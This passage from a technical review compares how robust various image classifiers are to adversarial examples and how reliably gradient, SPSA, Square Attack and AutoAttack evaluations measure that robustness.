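The conflict is partly about wording. Wang calls both families non-robust, while Yadav and colleagues call one more robust than the other, and both claims can be true of the same models. Yadav and colleagues say that the thesis tested support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels. A linear kernel gives a linear classifier, which nobody expects to be robust. In their own tests, the Gaussian support vector machine's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 8.3% on FashionMNIST at a budget of 20/255, and on KMNIST it was less accurate than LeNet at every budget up to 40/255. They write that Gaussian support vector machines are more robust than LeNet, but their KMNIST results support Wang.

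They attribute the remaining difference to the choice of kernel and to tuning. The Laplacian kernel explains some of it, since the Laplacian support vector machine was 18 points ahead of the Gaussian one on FashionMNIST at 8/255, but the two were equal on KMNIST at the same budget.

Tuning can matter as much. Fawzi and colleagues doubled the adversarial distance on digits by narrowing the Gaussian kernel. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) found that a less smooth Gaussian kernel made support vector machines harder to attack by gradient descent. A machine with a wide Gaussian kernel could therefore be as fragile as Wang reported, while one with a narrow kernel could be much less fragile.

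The loss may matter even more. With the Gaussian kernel on KMNIST at 40/255, switching from ridge regression to logistic regression raised robust accuracy from 12.5% to 73.4%. However, Yadav and colleagues tuned each loss separately, trying four length scales from 0.5 to 4 for logistic regression and eight from 0.05 to 6 for ridge regression. The two machines may therefore differ in length scale as well as in loss. Training both at the same length scales would show whether the loss or the length scale is responsible.

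A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, so it could be the explanation only if it was used in the later study, not in the thesis. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were developed for networks and may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because the loss of a kernel machine should vary smoothly with the input, and an attack that does not use gradients was weaker than projected gradient descent on all their kernel machines except those with random Laplacian features.

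The choice of data limits how widely their conclusion applies. They considered only datasets on which kernel machines can compete with networks in clean accuracy, and for images they considered only norm-bounded changes, not shifts in colour or small distortions of shape. Kernel machines had the largest advantages on small greyscale images. On CIFAR-10, the most varied images they used, the advantage was at most a few points over fully connected networks and doubtful over LeNet.

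## How do trees, nearest neighbours and different network designs compare?

To tell whether neural networks are unusually fragile, we need to compare them with more than kernel machines. Commenters on LessWrong argued about this in 2018 under the post *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. One wanted researchers to look for alternatives to deep learning that resist adversarial examples, and asked whether anyone had spent five minutes on how vulnerable gcForest, a model built from decision trees, was likely to be. Another replied that people had, and that "deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples".

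The first commenter doubted this, because Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument seemed specific to deep networks, and guessed that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, would be harder to fool. A third commenter defended the claim, arguing from Gilmer and colleagues' result on spheres that any model built from linear units with some nonlinearities is easy to fool in high dimensions if it makes any errors at all. The first commenter replied that the shape of the errors matters. If tiny red dots cover a white sheet, every white point is close to a dot, but a few large dots with the same total area leave most of the sheet far from red. This analogy fails on a high-dimensional sphere, where even one large cap of errors lies close to almost every point.

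A later LessWrong post, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), attributes adversarial examples to the differentiability of neural networks, which makes training possible but also helps an attacker. Decision trees are a good test of both explanations, since their scores are neither nearly linear nor usefully differentiable.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether pixel 300 is brighter than 0.5, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total determines the class. The total is therefore constant inside each box formed by the thresholds and jumps at the edges.

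Suppose three trees test one pixel each, adding 1 if the pixel is above 0.5 and subtracting 1 otherwise. An image in which these pixels are 0.51, 0.90 and 0.10 has a score of 1. Lowering the first pixel to 0.49 changes the score to −1. The score does not show how close the image is to the boundary, because it would also be 1 if the first pixel were fully white. Training does little to keep examples away from thresholds, since the usual rules for choosing a threshold depend on which side each training example falls on, not how far away it is. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each four tests deep, can contain 15,000 tests. For an image of 784 pixels, that is about 19 thresholds per pixel, so many pixels are likely to lie close to one.

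The gradient of such a score is zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent cannot use it. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, computed the exact adversarial distance instead. An attacker only needs to leave each pixel alone or move it just past one of the thresholds. Their optimization program therefore had one yes-or-no variable for each test. It found the smallest change for which the answers were consistent (a pixel below 0.3 is also below 0.5), each tree reached exactly one leaf, and the total had the wrong sign. They proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every ensemble, but the program solved it for the ordinary ensembles they trained.

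The task was to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST. They compared seven models on 100 test images that all seven classified correctly:

| Model | Test error | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest | 0.20% | Exact |
| Linear, two versions | 1.5% | Exact |
| Shallow maxout network | 0.20% | Exact |
| Network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Upper bound |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 0.25% | Upper bound |

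Apart from the linear models, the classifiers were almost equally accurate, so clean accuracy cannot explain their differences in robustness. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four measures of perturbation size, which were L1, L2, L-infinity and L0 (the number of pixels changed). The Gaussian support vector machine seemed the hardest to fool.

The distances for the last two models are upper bounds, so they could exaggerate those models' lead over the trees. However, the maxout network's distances are exact and were very similar to the deeper network's, so the trees' disadvantage against the maxout network is real. The support vector machine's first place is less certain, because a better attack might have found shorter changes.

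At least on this task, the doubter on LessWrong guessed wrong about random forests. A model can be very fragile without being nearly linear or differentiable. Either property could still cause fragility in networks, because trees may be fragile for a different reason.

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to lower the current ensemble's margin, then trained on both the original and altered images. The error rate fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, and the new ensemble was the hardest to fool of all the models they tested under L0, which counts the pixels changed. But it was easier to fool than the original ensemble under L1, L2 and L-infinity. The program did not finish on the new ensemble, so its distances are upper bounds. The gain under L0 could therefore be smaller than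 it looks, but the new ensemble is certainly worse under the other three norms.

In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) built trees by minimizing, at every step, a loss that includes the attack. They report that on three datasets the resulting ensembles were accurate and "nearly insensitive" to the attacks they modelled. Some of the fragility of ordinary trees therefore comes from their training.

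### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the closest example of the input's own class is at distance a, and the closest example of any other class is at a larger distance b. A change of length r can raise the first distance to at most a + r and lower the second to no less than b − r. The answer cannot change while a + r is smaller than b − r, so no attack can succeed with a change shorter than

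(b − a)/2.

If a is 3 and b is 4, the guaranteed radius is 0.5. This equals the adversarial distance if the two examples lie on opposite sides of the input along one line; in other positions the boundary is further away. With only these two examples, the L2 distance to the boundary is (b² − a²)/(2c), where c is the distance between them. If they lie at right angles as seen from the input, c is 5 and the adversarial distance is 0.7.

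The guarantee holds for any norm, as long as the classifier measures distance in that norm. It does not require smoothness or depend on the number of dimensions, but it is useful only if b is clearly larger than a.

On a training image, a is zero, so the guaranteed radius is b/2. For the photographs that Fawzi and colleagues used, this averages about three times the adversarial distance of their most robust support vector machine. But any model that memorizes its training images should do well on them. On new photographs, the nearest images of the right and wrong classes are often about equally far away. If a is 0.37 and b is 0.39, the guaranteed radius is only 0.01, and if b is smaller than a, the classifier gets the image wrong even without an attack. Nearest-neighbour methods are therefore most promising on data such as digits, where pixel distance separates the classes. Gaussian kernel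 machines with a short length scale, which behave much like nearest-neighbour classifiers, also did best on such data.

### Older methods of image recognition

Before deep learning, engineers usually built image classifiers in stages. A hand-designed program described the edges and textures in an image, a second step summarized those descriptions as a list of numbers, and a simple classifier used the list to label the image. Brunner's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2022), tested whether these systems were more robust to adversarial attacks than neural networks.

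The thesis used the same class-targeted attack on every model. The attack uses only the label that a model returns. It starts from an image that the model assigns to the chosen wrong class and moves towards the original in random steps, staying within that class. The steps are biased towards smooth patterns and the pixels where the two images differ most. A stronger version also uses gradients from a separate convolutional network. An attack succeeded if it found a change with an L2 length below 25.89 within 15,000 queries. For images with 268,203 values each, this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.05 per value.

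Brunner trained nine older systems and one convolutional network, Inception-v3, on 12,894 photographs in ten classes. SIFT and HOG are two ways of describing edges. SIFT describes selected points in an image, while HOG covers the whole image in blocks. These are the results for six of the older systems and the network:

| Description and classifier | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack succeeds | Stronger attack succeeds | Median queries, stronger attack |
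|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT (Fisher vector), logistic regression | 43% | 76% | 80% | 1,578 |
| SIFT (Fisher vector), linear support vector machine | 55% | 94% | 93% | 1,302 |
| SIFT (Fisher vector), boosted trees | 34% | 99% | 98% | 579 |
| HOG, logistic regression | 50% | 99% | 97% | 876 |
| HOG, linear support vector machine | 43% | 100% | 99% | 719 |
| HOG, boosted trees | 36% | 87% | 88% | 1,490 |
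| Inception-v3 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 610 |

Most of the older systems were slightly harder to attack than the network, but much less accurate. The stronger attack uses gradients from a convolutional network, which could put Inception-v3 at a disadvantage. However, the weaker attack doesn't use those gradients, and it also succeeded on every image.

No single component made a system robust. Logistic regression resisted the attack better than boosted trees when both used SIFT, but worse when both used HOG. Part of these differences may come from poor accuracy, because a class-targeted attack is hard if the model almost never outputs the chosen class. Brunner removed two such classes from the list of targets but kept golf balls and French horns, even though HOG with boosted trees recognized only 6% of golf balls and 16% of French horns.

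Training on more data also made the network harder to attack. Brunner trained Inception-v3 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted any answer outside the ten classes as a failed attack. The median number of queries rose from 610 to 1,421, and clean accuracy was 80%. Brunner describes this as comparable to the most robust SIFT system. The query counts are comparable, but the attack still succeeded on 99% of images, compared with 80% for SIFT with logistic regression.

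### Why can a convolutional network be easier to fool than a fully connected one?

A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so it can recognize an object wherever it appears. If it also averages each filter's output over all positions and treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined, shifting the image does not change its scores at all, a property called shift invariance.

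Singla, Ge and colleagues proved in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that it can be costly. Consider a linear classifier that has to give every shifted copy of an image the same label as the original. Their theorem says that such a classifier can separate two classes only by total brightness. Let

s(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d.

A linear boundary can separate the two classes, including all their shifted copies, only if every image in one class has a higher s than every image in the other. The widest possible gap between the classes, measured at right angles to the boundary, is then the smallest difference in s between an image in one class and an image in the other.

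This is because each pixel's value appears at every position as the image shifts. Averaged over all shifts, any weighted sum of the pixels therefore depends only on the total brightness and the sum of the weights. Unequal weights make the score vary between shifts, which can only narrow the gap.

Their example has one image per class. The first is a white dot of value 1 on a grey background of zeros, and the second is a black dot of value −1 in the same place. Without shifts, the images are 2 apart, and a boundary halfway between them is at distance 1 from each. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only s, which is 1/√d for the white dot and −1/√d for the black one. The adversarial distance is therefore 1/√d, which is 1/28, or about 0.036, for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by 1/784, a change too small to see, is enough to reach the boundary.

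A second theorem extends this to neural networks so wide that the neural tangent kernel describes them exactly. For two training images x and −x with opposite labels, a fully connected network with one hidden layer has the boundary x·z = 0, which is at distance 1 in the example. A convolutional network that averages over positions has its boundary where the pixels of z add up to zero, at distance 1/√d. The proof assumes that the networks have no constant terms, that they fit the two images exactly with the smallest function norm, and that the convolutional kernel meets a technical condition. Singla and colleagues also trained real networks, which do not meet these assumptions, and measured distances close to 1 and 1/√d.

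The boundary is so close because it is flat and the classifier is shift-invariant. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stores every shifted copy of both dots is also shift-invariant, but its boundary is farther away. The white dot is √2 from the nearest black dot, which is in a different position, so its adversarial distance is √2/2, or about 0.71, however many pixels the image has.

One of the paper's own experiments supports this reading. Singla and colleagues trained both kinds of network on two artificial datasets with 2,000 dimensions. In one, each class consists of n random vectors at right angles to each other. In the other, the vectors are sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. These are the average L2 lengths of the changes that fooled each network:

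| Vectors and network | 50 vectors per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The convolutional network was easier to fool on the random vectors and harder to fool on the waves. Singla and colleagues attribute this to dimension, because the shifted copies of a random vector fill the whole space, while a shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. The first theorem suggests another part of the explanation. The values in every wave add up to zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the two classes, and the convolutional network has to use a curved boundary.

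On real images, more shift-invariant networks were less robust. The cleanest test used MNIST and a network with one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image, and varied only the amount of wrap-around padding at the edges. The network gave shifted copies of a digit the same label 18% of the time with no padding, which makes it fully connected, and 98% of the time with full padding. The more shift-invariant versions lost more accuracy under attack. The attack used only ten gradient steps, so it may have missed closer adversarial examples for some versions.

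Their comparisons of ready-made networks are weaker evidence. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, is less shift-invariant than later ones and kept more of its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But it also differs from them in depth, size and clean accuracy.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them. It has no built-in shift invariance, so by the argument above it might be more robust than a convolutional network. Singla and colleagues attacked two transformers and two convolutional networks, all first trained on the same larger image collection, ImageNet-21K, and found that the transformers were more robust. The transformers were also less shift-invariant, giving two shifted copies of an image the same label 78% and 84% of the time, compared with 87% and 88% for the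 convolutional networks.

The transformers did not show the same advantage against Brunner's black-box attack. The weaker version succeeded on 92% and 86% of images against two transformers, and on 81% to 88% against five ordinary convolutional networks. The lowest rates, 73% and 72%, were for two EfficientNets, convolutional networks trained on noisy versions of 300 million extra images. The transformers had also trained on this collection, but without the same noise procedure, so the training method is a more likely explanation for the EfficientNets' lower rates than the extra data. The differences nearly vanished with the stronger version, which succeeded on 94% to 99% of images against all nine networks.

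None of these networks had adversarial training. With it, the differences are much larger. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four ImageNet networks trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The robust accuracies are for the same budget under AutoAttack, a standard combination of gradient and black-box attacks, on the same 1,000 images:

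| Network | Kind | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The transformer ViT-B/16 leads ResNet-101 by 7.5 points in the first two rows, but it is also twice as large and had a longer training schedule, a different optimizer and stronger alterations to the training images. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are almost the same size, and both trained for 300 passes through the data with the same kind of optimizer and schedule. Swin-L, the transformer of this pair, leads by only 2.2 points, or 22 images in 1,000, which could be partly chance. The convolutional ConvNeXt-L beats the smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, by 10.4 points. Size seems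 to matter more than design in this table, though four networks are too few to separate the two effects completely.

Results are similar on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues took from it in February 2025 included the convolutional ConvNeXt-L and the transformer Swin-L, a smaller version of each, and three models built on the trained weights of one or the other. On small images such as those in CIFAR-10, the leading entries have mostly been WideResNets, which are convolutional.

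However, larger networks are not always more robust. Yadav and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, WideResNet was more fragile than the much smaller LeNet on FashionMNIST. Paiton and colleagues found that using a larger network moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs only with adversarial training, and much less than the training did.

### Do blind and guided search rank designs in the same order?

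If directed and random search ranked designs in the same order, a tester could rank them with random noise alone. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both kinds of search on four designs of neural operator, a network that predicts a whole physical field, such as the pressure throughout a device. Each model takes 102 numbers as input, and their errors on unaltered inputs were nearly equal, at 1.3% to 1.5%.

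There are no classes here, so a search succeeded if it changed the predicted field by more than 30%. It could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the inputs with other values from a fixed, realistic range. The blind search made 50 random changes per test case. The guided search was a score-guided random search that builds new proposals out of earlier successes. These are the success rates on 310 test cases, with blind search first and guided search second:

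| Design | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0.3% / 9.4% | 0.3% / 13.1% | 0.3% / 22.6% | 0.6% / 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 0.0% / 8.6% | 0.0% / 22.6% | 0.6% / 47.7% | 1.6% / 62.3% |
| POD-DeepONet | 0.6% / 24.5% | 1.9% / 25.2% | 3.9% / 28.4% | 8.7% / 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 0.3% / 17.1% | 1.0% / 94.5% | 3.9% / 100% | 8.7% / 100% |

With one input, blind and guided search rank the designs in roughly the same order, but the blind ranking is unreliable because that search succeeded on at most two cases per design. With ten inputs, the rankings clearly differ. POD-DeepONet ties with S-DeepONet as the easiest design to disturb by blind search but is the hardest to disturb by guided search.

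The number of inputs each design is effectively sensitive to helps explain the reversal. Roy and colleagues measured it at about 1 for POD-DeepONet, 4 for S-DeepONet and 32 for the other two. A random search that changes ten inputs is ten times as likely to include POD-DeepONet's one sensitive input as a search that changes one, so its success rate rises. A guided search finds that input straight away and gains little from changing nine more.

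The gap in success rates between the two searches is partly due to how many changes each could try. The guided search could evaluate up to 6,000 changes per case with one input and 60,000 with ten, compared with 50 for the blind search. The blind search would succeed more often with as many tries, but nobody has measured how much more often.

Even two searches that both use information about the model can disagree. In a separate test with ten inputs, Roy and colleagues compared the guided random search with projected gradient descent:

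| Design | Gradient search succeeds | Guided random search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 36% | 36% |
| NOMAD | 82% | 66% |
| POD-DeepONet | 6% | 34% |
| S-DeepONet | 44% | 100% |

NOMAD is the most fragile design under gradient search, with S-DeepONet a distant second. Under the guided random search, which succeeded on every case, S-DeepONet is the most fragile.

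## Does a failed attack mean that no adversarial example is near?

On the neural operator S-DeepONet, gradient search often failed where guided random search always succeeded. So an attack can fail because the nearest adversarial example lies outside the permitted range of changes, or because the search went in the wrong direction. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between a model's true loss under the worst permitted change and the loss a particular attack causes "obscurity". If 75% of images survive one attack and only 10% survive a better one, obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 points. Obscurity depends on the attack as well as the model, so the same attack can be nearly perfect on one model family and useless on another.

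### Narrow Gaussian kernels

In a Gaussian kernel machine, a training example at distance r from the input contributes a term to the gradient whose length is proportional to

(r/σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²).

The gradient of the similarity to a training example is largest at a distance of one length scale, where its size is 0.61/σ. At five length scales it is 0.00002/σ, and at ten it is about 2 × 10⁻²¹/σ. If σ is small, most of the input space is many length scales from every training example, and a step proportional to the gradient barely moves the input there. Projected gradient descent in L-infinity uses only the signs of the gradient, so it keeps moving until the similarities are too small for the computer to store, which happens at about 14 length scales in 32-bit arithmetic.

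The direction can also be wrong. Suppose an input is a single number x, with one training example of the positive class at 0 and one of the negative class at 4:

f(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) − exp(−(x − 4)²/2σ²).

The decision boundary is at 2 for any kernel width σ. An attacker starts at −0.5 and follows the gradient to lower the score. If σ is 3, the search moves right and crosses the boundary. If σ is 1, the example at 4 has almost no influence, so the search moves left, away from both examples. The score then approaches zero but never becomes negative. The direction changes at a σ of about 2.13, so narrowing the kernel below that width makes this attack fail, even though the boundary hasn't moved.

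Han and Rubinstein found a similar switch on real data. They trained support vector machines to tell 3s from 4s in MNIST and gave a gradient attack 30 steps to change each answer:

| Length scale σ | Test accuracy | Attack succeeds on 3s | Attack succeeds on 4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
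| 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

They could predict the drop without running the attack by measuring the distance from each support vector (a training example with a nonzero weight) to the nearest support vector of the other class. This distance was below 2.8 length scales for all the 3s at σ = 4.5, but for only 0.3% of them at σ = 2.0. When the gap between the classes is much wider than the kernel, the search tends to get trapped in the gap.

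For machines with more than two classes, they proposed lowering the ratio f₁/f₂ of the top two scores instead of the top score alone. The case where one training example dominates each score, x₁ for the top class and x₂ for its rival, shows why this helps. When both scores are positive, lowering the ratio is the same as lowering ln f₁ − ln f₂. The logarithms remove the exponentials, so the direction of search becomes x₂ − x₁, which leads straight from the top class's example towards its rival's and doesn't depend on σ.

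On ten-class MNIST kernel machines with σ = 1, the ordinary attack succeeded on about 24% of digits and the ratio attack on 100%. The ratio attack's changes had an average L1 size of about 18, compared with about 20 for linear support vector machines, so by this measure the narrow-kernel machines were no harder to fool than the linear ones.

The remedy does not always work. On USPS, a collection of digits from envelopes, it raised the attack's success rate from 38.2% to only 71.2%, because the second-highest score was negative. It also can't be used on a two-class machine, where the scores are opposites and their ratio is always −1. The low success rates in the table were therefore not retested this way.

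This weakens the evidence that narrow kernels are robust. Yadav and colleagues found that shorter length scales generally helped Laplacian machines, but they measured the trend only with projected gradient descent. The attack's success rate would fall if the boundary had moved away, but also if the search had stalled. The boundary can move away, as it does in the four-pixel example, where we can calculate the distance exactly. To show the same for a trained machine, we need an attack that doesn't itself get weaker as σ shrinks.

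### Defences that hide the gradient

Decision trees have no useful gradient, so few people would take a failed gradient attack on them as evidence of robustness. That mistake is more likely when a model has a misleading gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for neural networks that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, which came from three sources, and each source had its own remedy:

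- Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real step forwards but uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans the image slightly, the substitute can be to leave the image unchanged.
- Some defences add randomness, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run a long chain of computations, through which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

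These remedies defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The accuracy of the four CIFAR-10 defences among them fell to between 0% and 9%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

1. A single-step attack beats one with many steps.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
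3. An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each is a sign that an attack is doing worse than it should. A white-box attacker, for example, can do everything a black-box attacker can. But the absence of these signs proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a defence that passed all five checks by adding random noise to a network's weights. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, the defence raised robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

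A failed transfer attack is even weaker evidence that no adversarial example is near. Uesato and colleagues tested a denoising defence that had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks. The defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against images made for the undefended network. Projected gradient descent on the denoiser and network together reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### Cross-checking with SPSA

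The usual cross-check is an attack that never computes a gradient. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates one from the model's outputs:

1. Draw a list Δ of d random signs, each +1 or −1.
2. Query the loss at x + αΔ and at x − αΔ, where α is a small number, and divide the difference by 2α. This gives the average slope between the two points.
3. Multiply Δ by this slope to get a rough estimate of the gradient.
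4. Repeat with new signs, average the estimates, take a step and move any point outside the budget back inside it.

For the score 3a + 4b − 5, the signs (1, 1) give a slope of 7 and a gradient estimate of (7, 7). The signs (1, −1) give a slope of −1 and an estimate of (−1, 1). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4), the exact gradient.

If SPSA succeeds on more images than projected gradient descent, something is wrong with the gradient. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA against a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG, a step with no useful derivative. SPSA reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 15% under a transfer attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SPSA left 51% accuracy and projected gradient descent left 47%. SPSA succeeded and projected gradient descent failed on only 0.2% of images. This last figure is more useful than the overall accuracies, because an attack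 that is weaker overall may still succeed on some images where the stronger attack fails.

### Masking in kernel machines

Yadav and colleagues ran both attacks on their kernel machines and networks. SPSA was the stronger attack only on the Laplacian random feature classifiers. These are the robust accuracies for one such classifier and two models without visible masking:

| Model and data | Gradient, 8/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | Gradient, 40/255 | SPSA, 40/255 |
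|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian random features, KMNIST | 84.6% | 30.1% | 71.2% | 8.1% |
| Gaussian random features, FashionMNIST | 42.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Laplacian support vector machine, KMNIST | 82.9% | 88.3% | 11.4% | 69.2% |

At 40/255, the first classifier seems to keep 71% accuracy, but SPSA shows that it does worse than guessing.

They blame the random numbers that define the features. Each feature is a wave across the input space, and the Laplacian kernel requires frequencies drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. About one Cauchy draw in 1,600 is more than 1,000 times the typical size. The Gaussian kernel uses normal draws, which rarely exceed five times the typical size. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so a few very high-frequency waves can dominate the gradient while contributing little to the score. SPSA limits the influence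 of these waves by comparing points a finite distance apart. A wave of height 1 can add at most 1/α to the estimated slope, or 1,000 when α is 0.001, even if its true slope is a million.

For the other models, Yadav and colleagues conclude that there was no gradient masking. Their check supports only the weaker conclusion that any masking was too mild for this version of SPSA to beat the gradient attack. They averaged only 16 random draws per step, or 32 for logistic regression. If the loss is linear near an image of 784 pixels, the average of 16 draws has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. Errors partly cancel over many steps, but the attack is still weak. On the Laplacian support vector machine at 40/255, the gradient attack would still have looked much stronger than SPSA if it had fooled only half as many images.

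SPSA is also poorly suited to the failure that Han and Rubinstein found. Yadav and colleagues set α to at most 0.001, so the two points SPSA compares differ by no more than 0.002 per pixel. This smooths out fast ripples, but on a wide plateau, or a slope that leads away from the boundary, SPSA fails in the same way as the gradient.

The most impressive kernel result, for Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, also lacks a published cross-check. The ten-class SPSA results for that model cover only FashionMNIST and QMNIST, and on both SPSA was weaker than the gradient attack.

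### Why score-guided random search works

Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps those that lower the right class's lead, uses no slope at all. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image:

| Network | Attack fails | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
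| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The query counts cover only successful attacks. A median of one on VGG-16 means that the attack's initial vertical stripes were enough for at least half of the images.

A simple model explains why guided search does better than blind sampling. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights of equal size and random signs. Blind sampling shifts every pixel by ±ε at random, and the best of 1,000 tries typically achieves about 3.2/√d of the largest possible change in the score. A guided search can instead divide the pixels into 1,000 blocks and flip the shifts in one block at a time, keeping each flip that helps. After about 1,000 queries, every block moves the score in the right direction, and the total change is about 25/√d of the maximum, or about eight times what blind sampling achieves. The change grows as √k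 with k blocks, much faster than the √(2 ln k) growth with k blind tries.

Progress is faster on real images because the weights are not random. Convolutional filters respond to compact patches, so a square with one sign per colour channel affects many filters strongly. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for squares. Even the scattered version succeeded on every image, so keeping useful changes matters more than their shape.

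Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, can succeed when gradients are a poor guide. This is the case for L2 attacks on the MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity changes. With changes limited to an L2 norm of 2.5, the networks' accuracy was 69.2% after one run of projected gradient descent, 36.0% after 100 restarts, and 2.4% after one run of Square Attack. But avoiding gradients doesn't make an attack reliable. SignHunter, another black-box attack, left accuracy at 94.9% because it tried only changes that shift every pixel by the same amount.

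Gradient attacks sometimes find more adversarial examples than random search does. On a CIFAR-10 network defended with logit squeezing, projected gradient descent with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 1.7%, compared with 7.2% for Square Attack, which uses random search.

### AutoAttack

Since no single attack wins everywhere, Croce and Hein combined four in AutoAttack (2020), which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes as a "parameter-free ensemble of complementary attacks". An image counts as robust only if all four fail:

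- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adapts as the search goes on.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a loss that divides the right class's lead by another gap between scores. The standard version aims at individual wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary, using a linear approximation of the boundary at each step.
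- Square Attack searches without gradients.

The second loss protects against a simple kind of masking because it is a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. Cross-entropy does change. If two classes have scores of 5 and 3, it assigns the second a probability of 12%. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the decision boundary where it was but lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes.

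Yadav and colleagues refer to AutoAttack, but they used only its APGD-CE attack, along with ordinary projected gradient descent and SPSA, all with cross-entropy loss. If a model's scores were large enough to flatten that loss, all three attacks would fail, and comparing their results would not reveal the problem. Logistic regression is the model most likely to have this problem, because minimizing its loss favors ever larger scores. There is no evidence that this happened, but running APGD-DLR would test for it with little compute.

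They also reported the lower of the two white-box attacks' robust accuracies, instead of counting an image as fooled if either attack succeeded. If two attacks each fool 30 of 100 images, and only 20 images are fooled by both, the lower accuracy is 70%, while the combined accuracy is 60%.

Running the whole ensemble would test the kernel machines better, especially because Square Attack makes large jumps that can cross a plateau. But Square Attack accepts a change when the difference between two scores falls, and Han and Rubinstein point out that this can happen because both scores shrink, without their order changing. For narrow kernels, the test should also include an attack on the ratio of the scores.

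### Bounds from both sides

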